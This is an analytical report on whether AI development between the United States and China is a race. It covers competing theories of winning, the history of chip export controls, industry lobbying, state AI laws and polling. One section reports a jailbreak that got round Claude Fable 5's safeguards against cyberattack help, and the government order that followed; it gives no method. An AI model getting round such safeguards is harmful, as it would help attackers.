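Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the most developed case that using a technology matters more than inventing it. His 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, change the balance of power when they spread through many industries. In the late 19th century, Germany led in some new industries, especially chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power because it spread machine tools and standardised parts across its economy. In the 1980s, Japan led much of electronics manufacturing, but American businesses adopted computers more widely and Japan never overtook the United States.

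On this theory, the country that gains most has many competent engineers who can adapt a technology to ordinary businesses. This gives engineers a better role than the catch-up argument does, because their job is to make an existing invention useful and they don't have to replace original researchers.

*Rethinking the Global AI Race* (Just Security, 2025), by researchers at CNAS, compares AI competition to a marathon and predicts that the largest rewards will go to countries that close the gap between invention and widespread use. The Stimson Center thinks China may already be years ahead in closing that gap, citing its 18 fully automated port terminals and 27 more under construction.

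Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The Stimson Center's article describes a Tsinghua University "hospital" where virtual doctors treat thousands of patients a day with 93 percent accuracy. In the original 2024 research, the patients were also AI programs, and the 93 percent was a score on medical exam questions. China is good at automating factories and ports, but much of the robotics and port equipment uses older software and has little to do with recent language models. Arcesati warns in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing's embrace of AI does not guarantee success, and Ding's own research has found that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it.

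The theory's main weakness is that AI may spread faster than earlier technologies. Electricity took decades to spread, which gave followers time to copy it. If AI systems begin to improve themselves, or can install themselves in a business without much help from engineers, a lead at the frontier could matter before the technology has spread widely. A lead also matters immediately in cyberattacks, so the diffusion argument is more convincing for factories and offices than for weapons.

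### Platforms, companies and a longer future

In an Asia Society article on four types of competition, the technology executive Alvin Graylin favours the platform race, in which developers around the world build on one country's models and then keep using them. He writes that Chinese open-weight models cost about a tenth as much to use as leading American ones, and that developers have made more than 180,000 versions of Alibaba's models. According to VandeHei, five of the six most popular models in September on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese.

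On this view, winning means having the most users, and there is no finish line. Its supporters predict that cheap, good-enough models will beat better ones that cost more. But Graylin also cites data from the coding tool Cursor, where the most popular model changed almost every month in 2025, as evidence that no laboratory can stay dominant. If developers switch that easily, a lead in users won't last either. OpenRouter's rankings are also a poor measure of the whole market, because they leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. Open-weight models also weaken the platform argument, since an American cloud company can host a Chinese model and keep the revenue.

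Graylin's account of why Chinese companies give their models away supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's idea that companies, not countries, are racing. Alibaba wanted customers for its cloud service, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted developers to build on its work. Chinese laboratories compete with one another to survive. Neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before R1 made the company famous.

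If companies are the real competitors, the pace of AI depends mainly on each company's closest rival. American companies would keep racing even if China stopped, and a government that wanted a slower pace would have to start with its own companies. This view explains companies' day-to-day behaviour well, but it understates governments' control over what companies need. Washington decides which chips Chinese developers can buy, and Beijing can push a company towards domestic ones, as it did with DeepSeek. Either government can therefore turn a company race into a national one if it decides the stakes are high enough.

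Dan Wang prefers to talk about "winning the AI future", a longer-term goal than winning a race. If followers stay close behind, as he expects, having the best model in any one year matters less than whether a country can power data centres, build things with AI and remain a place where people want to live and work. On this view, weak manufacturing in the United States is a problem that better models alone can't fix. This is a useful corrective to the race framing, but the goal is hard to test because almost any sensible economic policy could count as part of it.

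### The countries that the two-power picture leaves out

*The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a paper for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, concludes that there are two contests. For the United States and China, AI is "first-past-the-post", and having the best models, the most compute and the most talent matters a great deal. Most other countries will never train a frontier model, but they can get AI that is good enough without building it, because open-weight models have kept catching up with the frontier within months.

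Späth thinks these countries make a mistake when they copy the superpowers' strategy. A few companies or countries dominate each layer of AI, from chips to cloud computing, so full independence is unrealistic. These countries can still manage their dependence by choosing and varying their suppliers and negotiating the terms. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) similarly argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Jane Munga of the Carnegie Endowment says developers in Africa choose between American and Chinese models mostly on cost, access and control.

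This advice depends on someone continuing to release strong open-weight models. Chinese companies do it for commercial reasons, and Alibaba already keeps some of its best models closed. If followers stopped catching up, managed dependence would mean accepting whatever the two leading countries were willing to sell. Vashistha (2026) objects in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the rest of the world has little say in how companies build and test AI or how governments regulate it, and good access to models would not change that.

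### What each picture recommends

These pictures differ mainly on timing. If AI systems will soon be able to improve themselves, the single race is the most important contest, even if China's government hasn't entered it. If progress stays gradual, AI adoption and the strength of the wider economy matter more. A government that isn't sure which is true can still follow recommendations common to several pictures, such as helping businesses use AI, but the pictures have conflicting implications for export controls.

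| Picture | What counts as winning | What a government should do |
|---|---|---|
| Single race to AGI | Building AGI or superintelligence first | Speed up its own companies and deny rivals chips |
| Several races (Kahl and Mitre) | Leading in innovation, defence, the economy and global technology without a race to the bottom | Act on every front and cooperate narrowly on safety |
| Diffusion (Ding, CNAS, Stimson Center) | Using AI productively across the whole economy | Train people, modernise institutions and earn public trust |
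| Platforms (Asia Society) | Having the most developers and users, with no final victory | Support open models and limit export controls to military threats |
| Company race (Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke) | Beating rival companies, mostly in the same country | Regulate its own companies and talk to the other government |
| The AI future (Wang) | Remaining strong and prosperous over decades | Invest in energy, manufacturing and the capacity to build |
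| Middle powers (Späth, Leicht and Ball) | Getting good AI on acceptable terms | Vary suppliers, negotiate and adapt AI to local needs |

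## How has the race argument shaped laws and export controls?

Since 2018, company executives and officials in Washington have used the race with China to argue for almost every kind of AI policy, including larger military budgets, looser safety rules, a ban on selling advanced chips to China and, later, permission to sell them. Presidents and their agencies have accepted the argument more readily than legislators have.

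### From Senate testimony to a "Manhattan Project"

Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, used the race argument against regulation in April 2018, when senators questioned him about the Cambridge Analytica scandal over users' personal data. He warned that if America restricted work on facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors", according to Transformer. In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman had reportedly warned American spy agencies of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

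Defence contractors made a similar case for military spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale received a $249 million contract in 2022.

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. People from the commission and from CSET, a Georgetown research centre, later worked on chip controls in the Biden administration.

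The boldest official proposal came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, another body that advises Congress. Its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI, but its report gave little evidence that China had one. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission, also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to the military. Congress did not fund such a project the next year. In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI in scientific research.

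Presidents and defence secretaries have also used the race argument in orders to the armed forces. Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt frontier AI faster to avoid losing ground to rivals, while an accompanying framework barred some uses, such as removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put new models into use within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that the risk of moving too slowly outweighed the risk of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what its operators intend.

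### The chip controls

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in chips was no longer enough and that America needed as large a lead as possible. Three weeks later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls on chips for China. The policy has since changed direction several times.

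| Date | Measure | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Controls on the weaker chips Nvidia had designed for China | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory, and restrictions on many more Chinese companies | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter on paper, but Trump withdrew it in May |
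| April 2025 | Ban on Nvidia's H20, another chip designed for China | Tighter until Trump reversed it in July |
| September 2025 | Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions to companies that blacklisted firms own | Tighter until BIS suspended it in November |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for Nvidia's H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for foreign data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies | Tighter |

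The official reasons have changed too. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) justified its October 2023 rule as a way to stop China from using American technology to modernise its armed forces. Its November 2026 rule aims more broadly to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models for any purpose.

In private, officials seem to have thought in terms of a race much earlier. Transformer cites Axios reporters who interviewed Biden's senior staff in January 2025 and found that the staff saw every move as a way to keep China from "beating us to the AI punch". Officials also had good reason to worry about China's army, so the early controls might well have happened without any idea of a race, but that idea helps explain why the controls kept expanding.

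The Bureau of Industry and Security's December 2024 rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), covered high-bandwidth memory, which is now Huawei's main shortage. The Diffusion Rule then extended licensing requirements worldwide. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), it covered the parameters of some advanced models as well as chips. It sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy freely, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained barred from buying.

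Trump's officials scrapped the Diffusion Rule 48 hours before companies had to comply, calling it "burdensome", according to the research firm Kharon. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that BIS formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026, in the same document that restricted remote access to chips. That document also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the commerce secretary sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. All five countries had been in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier. The administration had therefore rebuilt part of the system it was abolishing, though with an exemption for American companies that report on their chips.

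### One framing, two chip policies

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended stricter enforcement of chip controls, but also helping American companies export complete packages of chips, models and software. Both measures fit the goal of winning the race because officials disagree about what winning means.

The Biden administration's view was roughly that if AGI is close and will decide the contest, China should have as few chips as possible until it arrives. Anthropic holds a version of this view. Several of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is close. David Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", and argued that Chinese AI running on American chips was better than China having a reason to build its own chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for months to sell to China, made much the same argument.

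The sellers won a large victory on 8 December 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China in return for a 25 percent fee to the government, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The formal rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), required officials to review each licence application instead of presuming they would refuse it. Exporters had to show that American customers would not wait longer for chips, and that shipments to China would stay at or below half of American sales. An independent laboratory in the United States also had to test the chips.

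BIS justified this by the need to maintain America's "technological superiority", which is also a natural reason to refuse the sales. The volume limit helps reconcile the two, because China could never buy more H200s than America had. But a limit of half is generous when China has so little compute of its own, and the H200s could still add a lot to its supply.

Beijing then resisted the sale. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that China had approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, but required most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland. According to *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026), Nvidia had $2.4 billion of sales to Chinese customers under these licences in the quarter to 25 October. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for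 permission to enter the mainland. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s but did not explain why.

An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong equal roughly two-thirds of the compute Huawei is making in 2026. Beijing was willing to keep that much compute waiting at the border to protect its own chip industry. This is a problem for the sellers' theory, which assumes that China will stay dependent on American chips if it can buy them.

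### Do the controls work, or do they help China build its own chips?

The best evidence that controls slow Chinese developers comes from the weeks after the November 2026 rule. Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and the new limits could push the release into 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. A person who knows its operations said Chinese data centres could not make up the shortfall.

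Moonshot's lag grows between releases, so releasing models less often would raise its average lag. If its models were five months behind on release, Moonshot would be eight months behind on average with releases every six months, and eleven with releases every year. China's lag would grow by less, since other Chinese companies would release models in between.

These figures come from anonymous sources and mostly concern delays that have not happened yet. Chip controls only partly explain the delay to GLM-5.5, because American companies' defences against distillation had already slowed it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects those defences to affect updates to existing models first, and the loss of compute to affect the large training runs behind each new generation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Z.ai has already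 partly worked around the problem by releasing GLM-5.4, which it says matches models three or four times its size.

Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, makes the fullest case against the controls in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 article in The Cairo Review. Triolo argues that they have cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars, provoked China into restricting exports of critical minerals and made cooperation on AI safety nearly impossible. Triolo also warns that Beijing might even act against Taiwan, where TSMC makes American companies' chips, if it believed those companies were close to AGI. Triolo adds that the leading Chinese developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the army, so the military justification for the controls is weak.

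Nvidia's sales have multiplied since 2022, so the controls do not seem to have crippled the industry, even if they cost it Chinese orders. The military point is also weaker than it seems, because an army can use a model that a civilian company has trained, especially if the company publishes it. Triolo is right about retaliation, though. In October 2025 China announced limits on exports of rare earths and magnets. After Trump met Xi in South Korea, China suspended those limits and Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year (Blank Rome, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*, 2025). The trade suggests that Washington did not consider every control essential to winning, or that it needed the minerals more.

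The most serious objection to export controls is that they speed up the development of Chinese substitutes. Without the controls, Chinese companies would mostly buy Nvidia's chips, and Huawei would have fewer customers and less money to invest. In response to the November rule, for example, Moonshot now plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

However, China set targets for making its own chips in 2015, seven years before the first American controls, and it restricted imports of the H200 when Washington allowed them. Beijing apparently wants its own chips whether or not it can buy American ones. Extra customers also cannot add much to Huawei's output while it is short of memory, but they could add more later by paying for new factories.

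Refusing to sell China chips gives its chipmakers customers, but refusing to sell it chipmaking machines and memory limits what they can make. The objection is therefore strongest against a policy of blocking chips while allowing sales of chipmaking machines. Triolo himself told VOA in December 2026 that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough compute for training. He called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

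Much of the dispute over export controls is about how long the race will last. Controls delay China now but may leave it with a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. That trade-off is attractive if the next few years decide the race, and much less so if the race lasts for decades. People on both sides accept the race framing, so it cannot settle the dispute.

### The order that took Anthropic's models offline

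In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, although its stated reason had nothing to do with a race. On 12 June it ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in America and those working for Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order by letter. The order was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

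Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. The company argued that the technique was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned the Commerce Department about the models, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The department lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks.

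Critics of the order brought up China. The Chinese company Z.ai had just released GLM-5.2, and Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, said Chinese military hackers were probably "laughing hilariously" at Americans cutting each other off, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. The government still kept one of the most capable American models off the market for 18 days. Officials publicly committed to winning a race will sometimes slow their own side when they see a specific danger.

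### The reaction to Kimi K3

Kimi K3's release a few weeks later set off the same argument about chips and a new one about Chinese software. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said on 22 July that Moonshot had built a system for secretly distilling American models on a large scale. He also said it had obtained servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and used additional compute in Thailand (Singh, *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*). Moonshot attributed K3's gains to its own design. Huang, then running Nvidia, also disagreed with the White House (Stan, 2026, *White House*).

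If Kratsios was right, K3 is evidence that the export controls can be evaded. Supporters of the controls would conclude that the government should enforce them better, while opponents would conclude that they cannot work. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, and BIS opened an investigation. When BIS extended its controls in November, it singled out five countries, including Thailand.

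The administration was also reportedly considering a ban or limits on foreign open-weight models. Since February, Chinese models had made up at least 30 percent of weekly business use on OpenRouter, so restrictions could hurt many American companies. A group of 179 start-ups wrote to the White House that cutting off such models would be "a tax on intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). Sacks, by then a former official, wrote that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop" and that America would keep winning if it avoided unnecessary rules. Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, called illicit distillation a national security risk.

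*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described Washington as unsure how tightly to guard American models, whether to restrict Chinese ones at home, and how to get other countries to use American AI. Each choice has supporters who say it will help America win. A ban on Chinese models looks like the weakest of the three, because anyone who has already downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* made a similar point, that nobody can stop software at a border.

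### Where the argument failed

The race argument has a mixed record against safety laws. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them for something risky, so it is unclear how much the warnings about China mattered.

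Opponents of regulation grew more ambitious under Trump, who revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day in office. Sacks said DeepSeek's R1, released the same day, showed that Biden's order had "hamstrung" American companies. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Supporters of the ban warned that America would otherwise lose the AI race to China.

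On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since some of the ban's supporters, including Senator Ted Cruz, joined the majority once they knew they had lost. Republican governors and state attorneys general wanted to keep their powers, and campaigners for children and musicians wanted to keep laws that protected them. A general warning about China was not enough to overcome opposition from people with something definite to lose.

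California then passed a narrower law, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not require particular tests. Industry opponents used many of the same arguments they had used against SB 1047, though Anthropic supported the bill. The race argument clearly failed to stop SB 53, but the defeat was modest because many of the obligations that companies disliked most had already been dropped.

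After the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws, its supporters turned to the president, the courts and the next election. The Action Plan, published three weeks after the vote, discouraged states from regulating AI. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, again citing a race with America's adversaries. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz helped to launch a political fund called Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry's agenda.

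### Does deregulation help win the race?

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the belief behind these efforts the "Regulation Sacrifice". It is the idea that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that national security is the goal, and asks whether deregulation serves it. The belief depends on three assumptions:

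1. Extra speed produces a lead that lasts.
2. Safety rules slow innovation substantially.
3. Racing without rules makes the country safer overall.

Abiri argues against the idea of a lasting lead, noting that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Percentage gaps are a poor measure of a lead, but Chinese developers have matched most American advances within months, which supports Abiri's conclusion. That conclusion does not refute the view of people like Sacks, who think a lead decays and a country has to keep renewing it.

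Abiri argues that clear rules attract investment and can even stimulate innovation, and that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD". That goes too far, because subsidies did a great deal for BYD. A review Abiri cites found that environmental rules usually have small effects on competitiveness, which supports the more modest claim that rules need not hold companies back much. But car makers do not usually measure their leads in months. A rule that delayed every American AI model by three months would matter if the US were only six months ahead, while a requirement to publish a safety plan probably would not.

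Abiri's third and strongest objection is that deregulation leaves a country more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation in the short run and to biological weapons later, and eventually encourages companies to release AGI that nobody can control. These dangers would come partly from the country's own models, so winning the race would not remove them. American rules can't stop a Chinese company from releasing a dangerous model, but they can keep an American company from releasing one first, which would delay the danger if Chinese developers depend on following American ones.

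The word "mutually" has less support. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe in The Wire China how Beijing has been strengthening its AI rules and working on a general AI law since 2023. Chinese companies narrowed their lag while their government was adding rules, which counts against the claim that regulation would give China the lead.

### Cause or pretext?

The article in Transformer draws on research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and others into how companies have used the race argument in lobbying. It shows fairly convincingly that some of them cite China in support of requests that have little to do with it. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, called it an open secret in Washington that "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". In its submission to the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every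 proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

The research documents what companies said, spent and gained, but it cannot show what officials would have done without them. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the think tanks that promoted chip controls.

In the fights over state laws, the race argument looks mostly like a convenient justification, because Meta and Andreessen Horowitz have commercial reasons to oppose safety rules whatever China does. For the chip controls, the race was a cause, probably along with ordinary military concerns. The controls would make no sense without a foreign rival. They cost American chipmakers sales, and Nvidia and a trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft opposed tightening them. Several of the officials who designed the controls had come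 from research on the dangers of AI, and they seem to have believed the race argument.

A company can also support a policy out of both conviction and self-interest. Anthropic appears to believe that democracies must build powerful AI first, and it also benefits when chip controls hold back Chinese competitors. Nvidia may sincerely think that selling chips keeps the world on American technology, but it would profit from the sales even if that were wrong. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each motive matters, so it is more productive to ask whether the policy works.

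Defenders of the framing can reply that the rivalry is real even if companies gain from warning about it. China's army wants AI, its hackers have stolen American military designs, and a jury has convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI secrets while working with Chinese start-ups. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee, called China "our foremost enemy" and welcomed the November rule as protecting "America's lead in the AI race".

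Critics concede much of this. Abiri accepts that AI raises real national security problems, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke expect competition between the two countries to continue. But while a real military rivalry is a good reason to keep the best chips from China and protect AI companies from spies, it is a poor reason to weaken copyright or stop California from asking companies for a safety plan, unless someone can show that these measures would change who is ahead.

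### How Beijing uses the framing

Chinese officials use the race argument differently at home and abroad. At home, they use it to support self-reliance, and state media and the security minister have presented AI as a contest with America. Abroad, they present China as the more cooperative country. Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for global AI governance in Shanghai in July 2025, days after Washington had promised American dominance in its Action Plan. Samm Sacks, who was there, heard a Chinese participant say that the American plan's first line had made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. American race talk therefore helps Beijing look cooperative and weakens the people in China whom Washington should most want to hear from.

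Beijing has also begun to treat its models as strategic assets. In October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed requiring export licences for the core technology of leading Chinese models, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The requirement would cover any model that has at least 2 trillion parameters, used at least 10²⁶ operations in training or ranks among the world's top ten on any of several measures. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also used the 10²⁶ figure. No released Chinese model is thought to have used that much computation in training, but four, including Kimi K3, have more than 2 trillion parameters.

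One stated purpose of the draft is to protect intellectual property, which Xi Jinping has described as a matter of national security. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so companies had a reason to publish large models before the rule became final. If Beijing adopted it and refused many licences, the best Chinese models would stop being free to download. A Chinese rule would then deprive American start-ups of the models they had asked Trump not to ban.

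## Does talk of a race change what the public supports?

In the one randomised experiment that tested race messages on Americans, the messages barely changed their views on AI policy. But the experiment dates from 2018, and all the participants first read that an arms race was beginning. In more recent polls, most Americans want their country to lead in AI and also want safety rules, and most prefer the rules when asked to choose.

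### The 2018 experiment

The experiment appears in *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), a report on American attitudes published by a research centre at Oxford University. The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults between 6 and 14 June 2018. Two philanthropies, the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and Good Ventures, funded the research.

All the participants read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were spending billions of dollars on military AI, surveillance and propaganda. Zhang and Dafoe then divided them at random into four groups of about 500:

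- The control group read nothing more.
- The second group read a nationalist message. It reported that some military and technology leaders wanted far more American spending on AI to stay ahead of China, and it quoted a leaked memo about China's "21st Century Manhattan Project".
- The third group read about the risk of war. The message warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI they could not control, and quoted Elon Musk on a third world war.
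- The fourth group read the same warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking, who said that researchers could still create AI "for the good of the world".

Everyone then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages". The table shows the percentages who agreed and disagreed. The rest were neutral, did not know or gave no answer.

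| Message | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49.4 | 13.8 | 48.5 | 15.7 |
| Nationalist | 47.8 | 17.0 | 45.9 | 18.5 |
| Risk of war | 46.1 | 19.8 | 50.3 | 15.7 |
| Common humanity | 49.7 | 12.9 | 51.2 | 15.2 |

Support for military spending was slightly lower in the group given the nationalist message than in the control group, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Only the message about war had a statistically significant effect, and it reduced support for investment.

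Zhang and Dafoe describe that effect as a 27 percent decrease in agreement, which is easy to misread. They scored answers from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"), and the average fell from about 0.61 to 0.45. That drop is 27 percent of a small starting average, but only about a sixth of one step on the scale. The share of people who agreed fell by three percentage points.

With about 500 people in each group, the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six points. The results therefore make large effects unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a shift of two or three percent of voters.

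Because the control group had also read about an arms race, the experiment tested whether a further argument changes people's minds after they have heard the race framing. It could not measure the effect of the framing itself, which would have required a group that read about AI without any mention of a race.

Many participants saw no conflict between investing and cooperating. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of the same report, gives a correlation of −0.05 between the two answers, so a person's view of one policy barely predicted their view of the other. Even among people who had read about the risk of war, the correlation was only −0.12, according to the Center's *Appendix C*.

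### What newer experiments add

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether describing AI development as a race or mentioning China changes Americans' support for AI policy. *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* (Lee, Larsen and Wu, 2025) is the closest recent work. The researchers reminded some Chinese internet users of the AI competition with America, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. Both reminders made people more willing to share personal data with private companies. The increase came mainly from men and people with a college education, and the researchers think nationalism is the likely reason.

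This result suggests that talk of a race can affect people in the rival country. If American sanctions make Chinese users more willing to give companies their data, the sanctions may slightly help the companies they are meant to hold back. The result doesn't contradict the American one, because sharing data is different from supporting faster AI development.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries, including the United States and China, that tested the design of AI rules rather than arguments about a race. Participants evaluated possible rules whose features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered. Support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and people in all three preferred government authority to company authority. Public opinion in the two supposed rivals is therefore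 more alike than the race framing might suggest.

### How much do Americans want to lead?

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans, which RAND paid for from its own income and philanthropic gifts. People rated how important it was for the United States to lead the world in developing and using AI, from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Thirty-seven percent chose 10, and 72 percent chose 6 or above. The figures for concern about China becoming the leader were almost identical.

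Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) is based on a survey of 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026. Forty-three percent said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34 percent said "somewhat" and 22 percent said "not too" or "not at all".

RAND's result sounds much stronger than Pew's, but most of the difference comes from the cutoff each used. In RAND's data, 44.5 percent chose 9 or 10, close to the 43 percent who chose the top two answers in Pew's. Counting everyone who considered leadership at least somewhat important would raise Pew's figure to 77 percent. Most Americans want the US to lead, but fewer than half feel strongly about it.

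Older people and Republicans are more likely to think leading in AI is important. In Pew's survey, 56 percent of people aged 65 and over thought it was extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. The figures were 54 percent for Republicans and 34 percent for Democrats, including people who lean towards each party.

According to Pew, 36 percent of Americans think China is ahead in AI, 12 percent think the US is, and 33 percent are unsure. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes a survey of more than 18,000 people by the consultancy Public First, in which majorities in 11 of 15 countries put China ahead. Much of the public therefore has the order wrong, since careful measurements put China about six months behind.

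Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think China is ahead (43 percent against 30) but less likely to think American leadership is very important. Thinking one's country is behind is therefore not enough to make leading a priority. The belief could still make people keener to race, because party loyalty affects both answers and may hide its effect.

### When people have to choose

Polls that make people choose between speed and safety get very different answers from polls that ask only about leadership and mention no trade-off, as in these three examples from two pollsters.

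*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which people chose between keeping rules on safety and data security and developing AI as quickly as possible. The question was not about China. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which the former Google chief Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position against rivals such as China.

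The other two questions come from a June 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans by the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI. TIME reported the results.

| Poll | Cautious option | Fast option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80 percent to 9 |
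| AI Policy Institute, 2024 | Take a careful approach that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and adversaries | Move as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first | 75 percent of each party chose caution |
| AI Policy Institute, 2024 | Use America's lead to enforce safety limits on every country | Build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China decisively | 50 percent to 23 |

More people chose the cautious option on every question, but the margin was smaller when the fast option was explicitly about beating China. The ratio was about nine to one in Gallup's question and about two to one in the last row. This may mean that race wording matters, but the questions also differ in other ways. For example, the cautious option in the last row has America stopping other countries from building powerful AI, which some cautious people might oppose. Only a randomised comparison could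 isolate the effect of mentioning China.

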